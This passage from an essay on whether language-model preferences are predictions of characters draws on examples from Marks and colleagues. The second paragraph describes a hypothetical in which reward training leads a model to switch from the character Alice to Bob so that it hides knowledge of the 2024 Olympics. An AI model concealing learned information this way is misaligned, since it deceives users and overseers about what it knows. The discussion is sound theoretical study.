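Even if the view passed such tests, that would not show that preferences are predictions. To predict a character, a model has to represent both what the character believes and what she wants. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A model that confused her beliefs with his desires would continue the story badly. They also describe the Assistant as a character with beliefs, goals and preferences, so their account keeps the distinction between belief and desire but places it in the character.

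Preferences can also affect which character the model predicts. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers reward the model for well-informed answers and for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer mostly as Alice but switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Every sentence would be a faithful prediction of what Alice or Bob would say, and neither character would want to hide anything. But the model would still conceal information it had learned, because the reward trained it to switch to Bob for those questions.
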